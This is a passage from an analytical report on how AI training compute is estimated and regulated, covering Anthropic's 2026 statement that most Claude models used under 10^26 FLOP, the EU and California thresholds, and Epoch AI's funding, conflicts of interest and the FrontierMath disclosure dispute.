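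This method has the same weakness as Epoch's imputation, because the researchers calibrated it on open models and applied it to closed ones. But its errors should be at least partly different. If a company had unusually good methods for training models in mathematics, that would distort an estimate based on a mathematics benchmark more than one based on a test of obscure facts.

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) estimates only a minimum size for a model, based on how much well-known text it has memorised. The minimum was correct for all 16 downloadable mixture-of-experts models in the test. The paper then applies the method to 21 closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba. Even a minimum far below the true size can be useful to a regulator, because it can rule out a developer's claim that a model is smaller than that.

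However, size is only one input to training compute. Suppose one of these methods correctly estimated that a closed model had a trillion parameters, and the developer had trained it on 15 trillion tokens. If the model used all its parameters for each token, training would have taken 9 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the European threshold. If it was a mixture-of-experts model that used a tenth of its parameters for each token, the figure would be 9 × 10^24, just below the threshold.

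## Developers' disclosures and official reporting as a check

The best check on an outside estimate of training compute is the developer's own figure. Researchers once had that figure for the largest models, because developers published it in the paper that introduced the model. OpenAI stopped doing so with GPT-4 in March 2023, citing competition and safety, and most of its rivals did the same.

| Year | Prominent model | What the developer disclosed about compute |
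|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | Total of 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 2022 | PaLM (Google) | Total of 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Nothing |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | Total of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | Vague remarks about scale |
| 2026 | Claude models (Anthropic) | An upper limit for most of them |

For its mid-2025 list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch took only one compute total (3%) directly from a developer. It calculated another seven, including the total for Llama 3.1 405B, from parameters and training text, and counting these brings the share to 24%. Costa's audit found no figure for any closed release of 2026, so the share among closed models may since have fallen to zero. Disclosure is especially poor for reasoning models. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that DeepSeek was the only developer that had shared details of how it trained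 them or divided its compute.

In the autumn of 2026, the leading companies began to publish more about their training, but still did not disclose total compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* broke down how the company uses its computing power. In one week in July, safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute and AI-driven research about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Converting these shares into FLOP would require knowing the total.

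On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of 13 models. Pretraining loss, measured before any reinforcement learning, is how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Pachocki suggested that companies agree on limits and not train past each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) called on Anthropic to publish its own figures.

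### Anthropic's statement of December 2026

Anthropic disclosed information about its training compute on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an article by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026). The same day, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute used to train Anthropic's models. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that had pushed the frontier of capabilities, and that many had taken much less. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Kaplan's article makes the same claim.

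*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post citing a later clarification by McCandlish, reports that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Developers have been adding compute in that phase, so a limit on pre-training alone would be much less informative. California's law also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so Anthropic's measure is probably close to the legal one there. It may be further from the European measure, which also counts much of the compute used to generate synthetic training data. In its account of Kaplan's article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) lists synthetic data among the things Anthropic still needs a lot of compute for, apart from the total for a single run.

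McCandlish gave no total for any model. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and one trained with 9 × 10^24 would both fit the statement, although only the first is above the European threshold. "Most" also allows for exceptions among the largest models, because a small model such as Haiku 5.5 counts towards it as much as a large one. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong user who replied to backslashN, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have exceeded 10^26 FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 too.

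Nesov's revision shows how an outsider can overestimate compute. He had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit arithmetic, the work of about 50,000 H100s. He now thinks 25,000 H100s using 16-bit arithmetic is more likely. Since H100s run half as fast in that format, half the chips would perform a quarter of the operations, or 7.5 × 10^25. Others have estimated model size from prices. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* treats the fact that Mythos cost about five times more as some evidence that it was about five times larger, but a company may also charge more because customers will pay it.

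None of this shows that Epoch's database is wrong. McCandlish was talking about models released in 2026, whereas the estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP is for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model. Costa's audit suggests that Epoch had no estimates for closed models from 2026, so the statement may not contradict anything in the database. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* dates the latest update of the model database to 24 November, ten days before the statement. Epoch doesn't appear to have replied publicly in the first day or two after the statement.

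The statement could still help to test Epoch's methods. Benchmark imputation overestimates the compute of unusually efficient models, which is the direction of error McCandlish described. If Epoch now imputed compute for the 2026 Claude models and most of the figures were above 10^26, that would be good evidence that the method overestimates Anthropic's compute.

Forecasts put the number of models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026 at 24 and about 30, but only three or four are publicly known. If one of the leading companies trained most of its models below that threshold, missing disclosures probably explain less of the gap than they seemed to, and the forecasts were too high.

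Anthropic has an interest in its claim that most Claude models in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOPs. Since June 2026 it has argued for lowering the threshold to 10^25, and its case is stronger if capable models fall below 10^26. The claim also reflects well on its engineers. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their data. But he also said that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, and that publishing the information put it at a competitive disadvantage. A company trying to avoid regulation would be unlikely to announce that the rules miss many of its models and then ask for stricter ones. The claim is probably true, but a company that wanted to avoid regulation could make the same claim, so a regulator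 would need some way to check it.

### Whether an accurate figure would track capability

Even if Anthropic published the exact training compute of every Claude model, legislators would still need to know whether compute is a good guide to what a model can do. According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that algorithms have improved so fast that training compute is now a much worse measure of capability than pretraining loss. He thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even without limiting the pace of its research.

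Kaplan doesn't think loss is a good basis for a limit either, because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. To show this, he compares OpenAI's published losses with the models' scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
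| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Kaplan, quoted in Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), concludes that loss "tends to give a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

A compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP would probably have led to the same mistake with these models, covering GPT-4.5 but missing o3. Epoch's evidence about OpenAI's hardware suggests that GPT-4.5 took at least 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, while its estimate for GPT-4o is 3.8 × 10^25. The nearly identical losses suggest that OpenAI built o3 on something like GPT-4o. In that case, o3's post-training would have had to take at least 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 1.6 times as much compute as the original model, to reach the threshold. For OpenAI's early reasoning models, Epoch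 assumed that post-training took between 1% and 30% as much compute as the original model.

As algorithms improve, a fixed compute threshold also comes to represent a higher level of capability. By Epoch's central estimate, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by two-thirds each year. After three years of such gains, 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP would achieve the performance that required 10^26 when President Biden signed his order in October 2023. Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25 would therefore be less strict, in terms of capability, than 10^26 was in 2023. However, Epoch's range for the yearly gain is twofold to sixfold, which would put the equivalent of the original threshold between 4.6 × 10^23 and 1.3 × 10^25.

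Even that range may overstate how well the rate is understood. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three estimates in which the compute needed for a given result halves every 8, 6 or 7.5 months, equivalent to yearly gains of about 2.8, 4 and 3 times. It argues that these estimates don't confirm each other, despite their similarity, because two concern training and are misleading for different reasons, while the third concerns the cost of running a finished model. It attributes most of the third gain to distillation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), an Epoch paper with funding from Google DeepMind, instead estimated the gains from benchmark scores. Its figures were higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them.

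Epoch's capability data also suggests that something other than compute has become more important. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Epoch gives a single growth rate for training compute since 2020, so faster growth in compute is an unlikely explanation. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already warned that laws on frontier AI largely assumed developers would make models more capable by scaling up pre-training, just as companies were turning to other methods.

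### The case for compute as a first filter

These are good reasons not to treat FLOP as a measure of danger. But a regulator with limited staff still has to decide which models to examine first, and compute has advantages for this that the alternatives lack. Erben and colleagues accept that compute's link with capability has weakened, but they think it is still the best available proxy before a model is in use and that other measures meet a regulator's needs less well.

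A developer can estimate a training run's compute before the run starts. It can measure loss only once pre-training is under way, and it can't get a capability score that includes the effects of reinforcement learning until the model is nearly finished. By then, the developer may already be using the model internally.

Compute also has the same unit at every company, apart from the differences in what to count. Loss figures are harder to compare because OpenAI measured loss on a small sample of its own code and Anthropic used different data, so the two sets of figures can't show which company's models are better. The relationship between loss and capability isn't stable either. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025, but Radar Digital reports that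 capability measures showed no equivalent acceleration.

Loss would also be easier to manipulate than compute. 机器之心 summarises several ways that Kaplan thinks a developer could make loss look worse without harming the final product, such as changing how quickly the model learns late in pre-training. This would do little commercial harm, since customers don't pay for low loss. Compute is harder to hide because it leaves evidence such as chips, electricity use and invoices. Kaplan also fears that a limit on loss would push companies towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be less safe. A FLOP total would at least include that extra training.

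If better algorithms are the main problem, legislators could keep using compute and lower the threshold, as Anthropic proposes. Erben and colleagues recommended the opposite to the EU in 2025, a rise to 10^26 FLOP. If some of the models that pushed the frontier in 2026 took less compute than that, the higher threshold would miss models it was meant to catch. Keeping 10^25 would catch more of them but also cover many older and weaker models. A regulator could reduce the extra work by asking only for a short notification above 10^25 and using capability tests to decide which developers have heavier duties.

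According to Faisal, Kaplan wants regulators or companies to track capability after training, test whether models can evade monitoring, and measure how much AI is speeding up AI research. He gives the Epoch Capabilities Index as an example of a capability measure. If governments followed this advice, they would rely less on Epoch's compute estimates but might rely more on Epoch overall because of its index.

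A company's total compute may be more informative than the compute it uses for one model. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since companies need it for experiments. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch's Josh You estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Renting H100s at $2 per hour, a run at the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cost $70 million to $140 million, or about 1% of that quarter's spending. A rule about single runs therefore does not cover most of the computing that leads to better algorithms.

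backslashN worries that the December statement is bad news for international agreements that would restrict AI by monitoring large clusters, because smaller, unmonitored ones might be enough to train dangerous models. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. Suppose that Anthropic needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the first Fable 5 model, and that methods have since become three times as efficient. Matching that model would still take 10^26, and a stronger model would take more. Monitoring compute could then still work for a time, but governments would have to keep lowering the amount they watched for.

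### What regulators receive and how they could check it

Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that it will. The notification must include the information needed to show this. The developer must also keep technical documentation covering the compute and time used for training, which the AI Office can ask to see. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2026 the Commission can fine a company simply for refusing a request for information. It can also restrict access to a model, wherever the company has its headquarters.

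If Anthropic offers Claude models in the EU that took between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP to train, the Commission should already have the details that McCandlish left out.

American states ask for much less information about compute, and the federal reporting requirement ended when Biden's order was revoked. Under California's SB 53, frontier developers work out for themselves whether a model has passed 10^26 FLOP, and they don't have to file the total. The law doesn't require a transparency report for the release of a Claude model below that figure, even though Anthropic may have to publish one for a larger model.

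Erben and colleagues distinguish checking a declared figure from finding runs that a developer hasn't declared. They propose that developers report by both direct methods, which would reveal careless mistakes in declared figures. This would be less useful against deliberate lies, because the same company supplies all the numbers and could make them agree.

Cloud companies' records would provide separate evidence, and Erben and colleagues think these companies could confirm a customer's computing use without seeing anything proprietary. A training run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP, at 40% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, would take about 28 million H100-hours and cost about $56 million to rent. If a start-up declared a run of this size but had paid for twice as many hours, a regulator would have reason to ask why. The same difference would be too small to notice in the total spending of a company that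 spends $10 billion a quarter. A regulator would need logs that show which chips were used for which training run, and for how long.

The register of large clusters that they suggest has a similar limitation. Officials could use it to find an unfamiliar company with enough chips for a run above the threshold, but they would learn little about the leading developers, which all have enough. Colossus 2, the largest known site, could perform 8 × 10^25 operations in about 25 hours. Erben and colleagues also suggest protecting whistleblowers, which may be the best way to learn about a hidden run at a company that trains models constantly.

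They would like developers to notify the regulator when committing resources to pre-training, and they want clearer guidance on how certain a developer must be that a run will exceed the threshold. Early notification gives officials time to prepare, but the compute figure would be a forecast. Developers can extend a run or add reinforcement learning later, so the regulator would need an updated total when the model is finished.

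The public won't see most of this. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk but also to protect trade secrets, and the Commission can name a model without revealing its FLOP total. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to that of staff. Anthropic says its evaluators will monitor measures like those it published in September. Evaluators could confirm a claim like McCandlish's, though the company might still keep the exact figures secret.

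Researchers and California legislators therefore still have to use public estimates, even for models whose exact compute the Commission knows. The Commission also needs outside estimates, because it has no declaration to check when a developer fails to notify it. If Epoch estimated that an undeclared model used well above 10^25 FLOP, the Commission would have a good reason to ask the developer for its records, even if the estimate could be off by a factor of three.

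## Funding records and the FrontierMath dispute: how independent the data is

A developer that received such a request would have reason to ask who paid for the estimate. Most of Epoch's money comes from one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Some of the rest comes from the AI companies whose models Epoch measures.

### Donors

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists grants from Coefficient Giving, along with other donations of $70,000 or more. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, do most of their giving through Coefficient Giving.

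| Year | Coefficient Giving | Other listed donors | Coefficient's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $1,960,000 | – | 100% |
| 2023 | $7,111,123 | $100,000 | 99% |
| 2024 | $4,132,488 | $80,000 | 98% |
| 2025 | $8,570,000 | $1,385,000 | 86% |
| 2026, to October | $26,072,096 | $646,000 | 98% |
| **Total** | **$47,845,707** | **$2,211,000** | **95.6%** |

The total leaves out a grant from the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, for which Epoch gives no amount. That grant would have to exceed $3 million to bring Coefficient's share below 90%.

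Almost half of the money Coefficient has given Epoch came in a single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026. At Epoch's 2025 spending of $5 million a year, the grant would last four and a half years. If spending kept rising by 70% a year, as it did in 2025, the grant would run out in the spring of 2028.

The funder's own records mostly agree with Epoch's. Open Philanthropy recorded the largest grant of 2023 at $6,922,565, the same amount Epoch gives. *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* (2025), a record from Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, lists the next large grant at $4,132,488, which also matches Epoch's figure. But it dates that grant to February 2025, ten months later than Epoch does.

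Open Philanthropy lists both grants under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", along with an earlier $42,000 for a research group led by Jaime Sevilla, now Epoch's director. So the money has come from the part of the funder that works on AI risk. Most of it was general support, which Epoch can spend on projects it chooses, though $2.74 million in March 2026 was for the data-centre tracker.

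### Clients, shares and the board

Epoch also sells its services. Epoch AI's *Work with our experts* offers commissioned reports, tests of AI models, monitoring of particular data centres, and a retainer that gets clients an answer within 24 hours. Its clients include these:

| Client | Work | Years |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | FrontierMath benchmark; audit of its data; a verifier for a second maths benchmark | 2024–2026 |
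| Google DeepMind | Joint report; model evaluations; test of an AI "co-mathematician" | 2024–2026 |
| xAI | Model evaluations | 2025 |
| Anthropic | Small pilot for a benchmark | 2024 |
| EU AI Office | Technical consultations | 2026 |
| UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Consultations | 2024–2025 |
| Sequoia Capital and Bridgewater (investment firms) | Research on reinforcement learning; consultations | 2025–2026 |

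The four AI companies in this table developed at least 20 of the 33 models above 10^25 FLOP on Epoch's mid-2025 list. None of them is known to have paid for a compute estimate, so Epoch's position is less awkward than that of a credit-rating agency paid by the companies it rates, but the companies with the most at stake in the list are still Epoch's customers.

Epoch doesn't disclose how much each client paid, and its published totals allow only a rough estimate. According to Epoch AI, donors and collaborators gave it $10.3 million in 2025. Subtracting the listed donations leaves about $0.3 million for 13 commissioned projects, small gifts and the Schmidt grant, which seems too little. The 2025 total was 40% higher than the 2024 total, which implies that Epoch raised about $7.4 million in 2024. Subtracting that year's listed donations leaves $3.1 million, or over 40% of the total. Epoch may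 have counted some money in a different year from the one on its list. But it was also building FrontierMath for OpenAI in 2024, so paid work may have made up a much larger share of its budget than one would expect from the list of donors.

Epoch holds part of its savings in semiconductor and AI shares, within what it calls a diversified portfolio. It reasons that the shares will gain value in the scenarios where its work matters most. It does not name the companies or give the size of the holdings. Because Epoch also publishes estimates of chip sales, these holdings create an obvious conflict of interest, which could grow if it invests some of the October grant.

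Two of the board's four members are executives, Sevilla and the chief operating officer María de la Lama, according to Epoch AI's *María de la Lama*. The other two, Tom Davidson and Ajeya Cotra, have both worked for Epoch's main funder. Davidson was at Open Philanthropy when he advised the new organisation in 2022, as Epoch AI said at the time. Cotra led Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety programme in 2024 and contributed to its AI strategy in 2025, the year of the $8.5 million grant, according to METR's *Ajeya Cotra*. She now works at the evaluation group METR, which has hired Epoch to build a benchmark.

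There is no sign that either of them was involved in the grants to Epoch, and people who understand this work well enough to oversee it are likely to have worked for a large funder of it. But no board member is clearly independent of both Epoch's management and its funders. Epoch AI's *We're a team of scientists investigating the future of AI* also lists several outside advisers, including Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI.

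### The FrontierMath dispute

FrontierMath is a set of difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models. The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot, and Epoch then approached several possible funders before reaching an agreement with OpenAI.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms with OpenAI, which commissioned 300 problems and owns them all. OpenAI receives the text of every problem and the solutions to all but 50 held-out problems. Epoch may test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly.

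Epoch asked for permission to disclose OpenAI's funding before it announced FrontierMath in November 2024, but didn't get it in time and left OpenAI out of the announcement. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed to the benchmark. According to a post on the forum LessWrong, which The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* summarises, most of them believed that their problems would stay private and that only Epoch would use them.

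On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it had solved 25.2% of the FrontierMath problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. The same day, Epoch added a footnote to its paper thanking OpenAI for "their support in creating the benchmark". Epoch didn't mention in the footnote that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the answers.

That came out in January, after an Epoch contractor complained in the LessWrong post that the mathematicians had not been told. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised. He said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*). The headline quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who was attacking OpenAI's presentation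 of o3.

Epoch AI didn't disclose the funding publicly because of OpenAI's contract terms, which it had accepted. But Epoch acknowledged in its clarification that it had always been free to tell contributors that an AI company was paying. In June 2025 Sevilla wrote that Epoch had told only the contributors who asked, which left many of the mathematicians unaware.

Epoch also gave conflicting accounts of the held-out problems. Besiroglu wrote as if the set already existed and Epoch could use it to check OpenAI's results independently. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said that the set was still in development and that Epoch couldn't vouch for OpenAI's score until it had used the set. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer called the messages muddled and argued for testing o3 on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. This is a stronger test than the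 one in the contract, because a company that has the text of a problem can pay a mathematician to solve it.

Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3* that Epoch's own test of o3, published in April 2025, produced a lower score than OpenAI had announced. The two tests may have used different model versions or settings, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI had misused the problems. Still, Epoch was willing to publish a result that embarrassed a client, even though that client owned the benchmark.

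### What changed afterwards

In June 2025, Sevilla promised that Epoch would own any benchmark it developed in future and give all AI companies equal access to it. Epoch would also tell contributors about the funding without being asked, and name who had paid for each benchmark when releasing it.

Epoch has kept its promise about disclosure. It states the OpenAI funding on its FrontierMath pages, and Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) repeats the statement beside its chart. The rules on ownership and access didn't apply to Tier 4, a set of 50 more problems that OpenAI had already commissioned and Epoch delivered in 2025. OpenAI was again the only company with access, though Epoch held back 20 of the problems.

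OpenAI and Epoch AI have kept working together. In 2026 OpenAI paid for an audit of FrontierMath's data and for a verifier for Epoch's *Open Problems*, a benchmark of unsolved mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes the new benchmark as a way to see how often AI succeeds on problems that mathematicians care about. Schmidt Sciences paid for the benchmark's pilot. Epoch hasn't published the terms of the verifier contract, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI gets anything that its rivals don't.

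In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out in June. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in all. The review may have been the audit that OpenAI paid for. Epoch was open about the result, even though it damaged Epoch's best-known product.

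The FrontierMath errors also matter for the compute data. Experts had written and vetted the problems, and AI companies had used them in their announcements, yet the errors remained for 18 months until someone checked the whole set. Outsiders can inspect Epoch's compute estimates more easily than secret maths problems, but nobody appears to have published an equally thorough review of them.

Besiroglu and three colleagues left Epoch in 2025 to found Mechanize, a start-up that makes training data. Its natural customers are the companies that Epoch measures. Sevilla responded that Epoch employs people with very different beliefs about AI and that it is natural for some to leave, as Marius Hobbhahn had done to work on AI safety. He added that Epoch may negotiate a fair price when staff want to make money from work they did there.

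That answers the charge that Epoch was a front for one side, but not the more ordinary concern that an analyst who hopes to sell to OpenAI or Google next year has a reason to stay on good terms with them this year. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes cooling-off periods among the protocols for a programme that lets outside groups examine the company's models and safeguards. Epoch mentions no such rule in its funding disclosures.

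### Which way a bias would push the compute figures

If Coefficient Giving's interests affected the data, they would probably make growth look faster. A funder concerned about advanced AI has a stronger case for its grants if training runs are growing quickly, and so does Epoch when it asks for money. However, Coefficient also uses Epoch's figures to judge when advanced AI will arrive, so overstating growth would mislead Coefficient itself.

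The shares and the investment clients would both create pressure for higher estimates of chip sales and data-centre capacity. But Epoch has published some unwelcome findings, including tentative signs that growth in new computing power was slowing. Stewart (2026), in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, summarised a new Epoch test of whether AI can automate AI research with the answer "not yet".

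It is harder to say which compute estimates AI companies would want. A company close to a legal threshold would like a low one. A company raising money might prefer a high one, because a huge training run impresses investors, though Anthropic recently presented low compute as a sign of efficiency. xAI is a good test case. It paid Epoch to evaluate Grok 4's mathematics in the same year that Epoch put Grok 4 at the top of its list of training runs, on evidence that included a good deal of guesswork. If the estimate is too high, the error might benefit xAI. But Epoch also called xAI's public statements vague and published the assumptions behind the figure, both of which it could have left out if it wanted to please its client.

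A biased analyst could shift an estimate without falsifying anything. Assuming that chips ran at 50% of their peak speed instead of 30% raises an estimate by two-thirds, and Epoch regards both figures as normal for large runs. A much smaller change would move Mistral Large, which Epoch puts at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, below the European threshold. Individual estimates near a threshold are therefore the most vulnerable to bias, even when the analyst is unaware of it.

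The growth rate is much harder to distort. If training compute had really grown fourfold a year for five years, an analyst who wanted to report fivefold growth would have to inflate the latest estimates threefold relative to the earliest, across dozens of models from rival companies, and write a plausible note for each one. Choosing which models to include would be an easier way to get the same result, so the changing definitions of "notable" and "frontier" deserve closer scrutiny than the arithmetic.

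Clients could also affect the data through what Epoch leaves out. In 2025 Sevilla wrote that Epoch was considering testing models for AI companies before release but was worried that confidentiality agreements would stop it from sharing what it learned. If an Epoch analyst learned a model's true compute during such work, they might find that the public estimate was wrong by a factor of three but be unable to correct it. The same difficulty could arise with governments, since Epoch accepts that it sometimes can't publish its work for them.

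### Epoch's replies

Epoch answers questions about its independence mainly by saying that it doesn't lobby, that it seeks full editorial control over anything it publishes, and that it discloses who funds its work.

The claim about lobbying is probably true if "lobbying" has its ordinary meaning. But Epoch AI also says that it "does not make policy recommendations", although Sevilla, its director, co-wrote the advice by Erben and colleagues to raise the European threshold. The study's disclaimer about its authors' employers would be adequate for a junior researcher, but it is hardly adequate for someone who runs the organisation.

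The higher threshold Sevilla recommended would free many developers from legal duties, including some of Epoch's clients, and reduce the workload of the AI Office, which is now a client too. But the recommendation went against the apparent leanings of Epoch's main funder, which provides most of its money and, given its concern about AI risk, would more likely have preferred a lower threshold. The most likely explanation is that Sevilla and his co-authors believed what they wrote. Epoch could still avoid questions about whose interests such advice serves by having its director set out the options and leave the recommendation to others, or by admitting that its neutrality doesn't extend to its staff's outside work.

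Epoch doesn't promise to refuse work that would deny it full editorial independence. Editorial independence is one of six questions it asks itself when choosing a partner, along with whether it is "striking a good deal". The original FrontierMath contract would have met that standard in one respect, since Epoch could publish any score it liked, but Epoch couldn't say who had paid for the benchmark. The o3 result of April 2025 is better evidence of Epoch's independence than the policy is.

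Epoch discloses much more than it did in 2024, and its list of donors is unusually detailed. Its main omission is how much it receives for paid work. By comparison, under its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the share of its revenue that comes from AI developers and their employees each year. In 2025 it took no money from the companies themselves, but 32% came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Those percentages are high enough to raise questions about Transluce, which readers can ask because the figures are public. If Epoch published the share of its income that comes from AI companies, that would settle whether most of the unexplained $3.1 million of 2024 came from OpenAI.

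### How much protection open data gives

The strongest safeguard against bias is that anyone can download the database, read the note behind an estimate and redo the calculation, which makes its figures easier to challenge than most official statistics. A sceptic can remove every model made by one of Epoch's clients and see whether the trend changes, though on the list above 10^25 FLOP this would leave 13 models at most. Someone who thinks Epoch is too generous to xAI can recalculate Grok 4's training compute with a lower utilisation.

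Open data works well for checking Epoch's arithmetic and visible assumptions. It is less useful for checking Epoch's choice of what to look for, because a model missing from the dataset has no note explaining its absence. It also can't reveal what Epoch's staff know in confidence, and the method for finding Chinese clusters was never public. If Epoch and its critics all believe the same mistaken press report about OpenAI's chips, they will all reproduce the same wrong number, even when the data is open.

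In a more demanding check, a second team would estimate the training compute of a few dozen recent models without seeing Epoch's figures, then compare the results. It would be evidence of bias if Epoch's estimates were consistently higher or consistently lower than the second team's for its clients but not for other companies. Developers' own totals would be a better comparison than a second team's estimates, where regulators can get them.

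### Relying on a few measurement groups

Sevilla wrote in 2025 that he knew of no other organisation in Epoch's niche, and named Our World in Data, Artificial Analysis and Stanford's AI Index as the closest comparisons. None of them could easily take over the compute estimates. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks finished AI models, can serve as a check on Epoch's capability scores but has no comparable record of training runs. Epoch AI says it supplies the AI Index's information on models and training costs, so the Index would lose that source if Epoch stopped.

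METR's task-length estimates have become a standard way to track AI agents, much as Epoch's figures have for compute. The two groups also have ties to the same small network of people and organizations. METR grew out of a project at the Alignment Research Center (METR's *Emma Abele*), to which Open Philanthropy had recommended about $1.5 million in grants in 2022. In 2024, METR's *Holden Karnofsky* listed Open Philanthropy's co-founder as an unpaid adviser and disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president. Cotra works at METR and sits on Epoch's board.

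Three of Epoch's seven founders also wrote studies for the European Commission's collection on general-purpose AI. Sevilla and Lennart Heim worked on the compute threshold, and Hobbhahn co-wrote *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), on how to judge models by what they can do. In November 2026, OpenAI chose Apollo Research, which Hobbhahn founded, for its programme of outside assessments, along with METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

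None of this implies they coordinate their findings. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu left the same organisation with nearly opposite aims. But people who trained together and read each other's drafts tend to share assumptions, and groups that depend on the same funder could all shrink at once if it changed its priorities. It would then be hard to find a reviewer who knew the subject and had no connection to the authors.

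In October 2026, according to Stewart, Epoch also launched a programme to review the quality of other groups' benchmarks. Its experience with FrontierMath suggests that such reviews are badly needed. Epoch will be grading the work of organisations that may also be its clients or competitors, or may share a funder with it.

Epoch has already retired its GPU clusters database, which the Federal Reserve and the KIRA Center had both used to compare countries. The replacement is better but counts individual sites differently, so nobody can simply extend the old comparisons. If Epoch stopped updating the model database, the licence would let anyone copy the file and continue it. The past estimates would survive, and the formulas are public. But within weeks the database would begin to lack the newest models, which regulators care about most.

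Replacing Epoch's work would be cheap by government standards. Its spending in 2025 was about $240,000 per full-time employee, so a team of five would cost roughly $1.2 million a year. The data-centre tracker would probably cost more, since Coefficient's grant for it was $2.74 million. Stanford, the Joint Research Centre or a national statistics office could hire such a team, and SemiAnalysis already does some of the work for paying customers. Recruiting staff would be harder than raising the money, because many of the people who know how to make these estimates have worked at Epoch.
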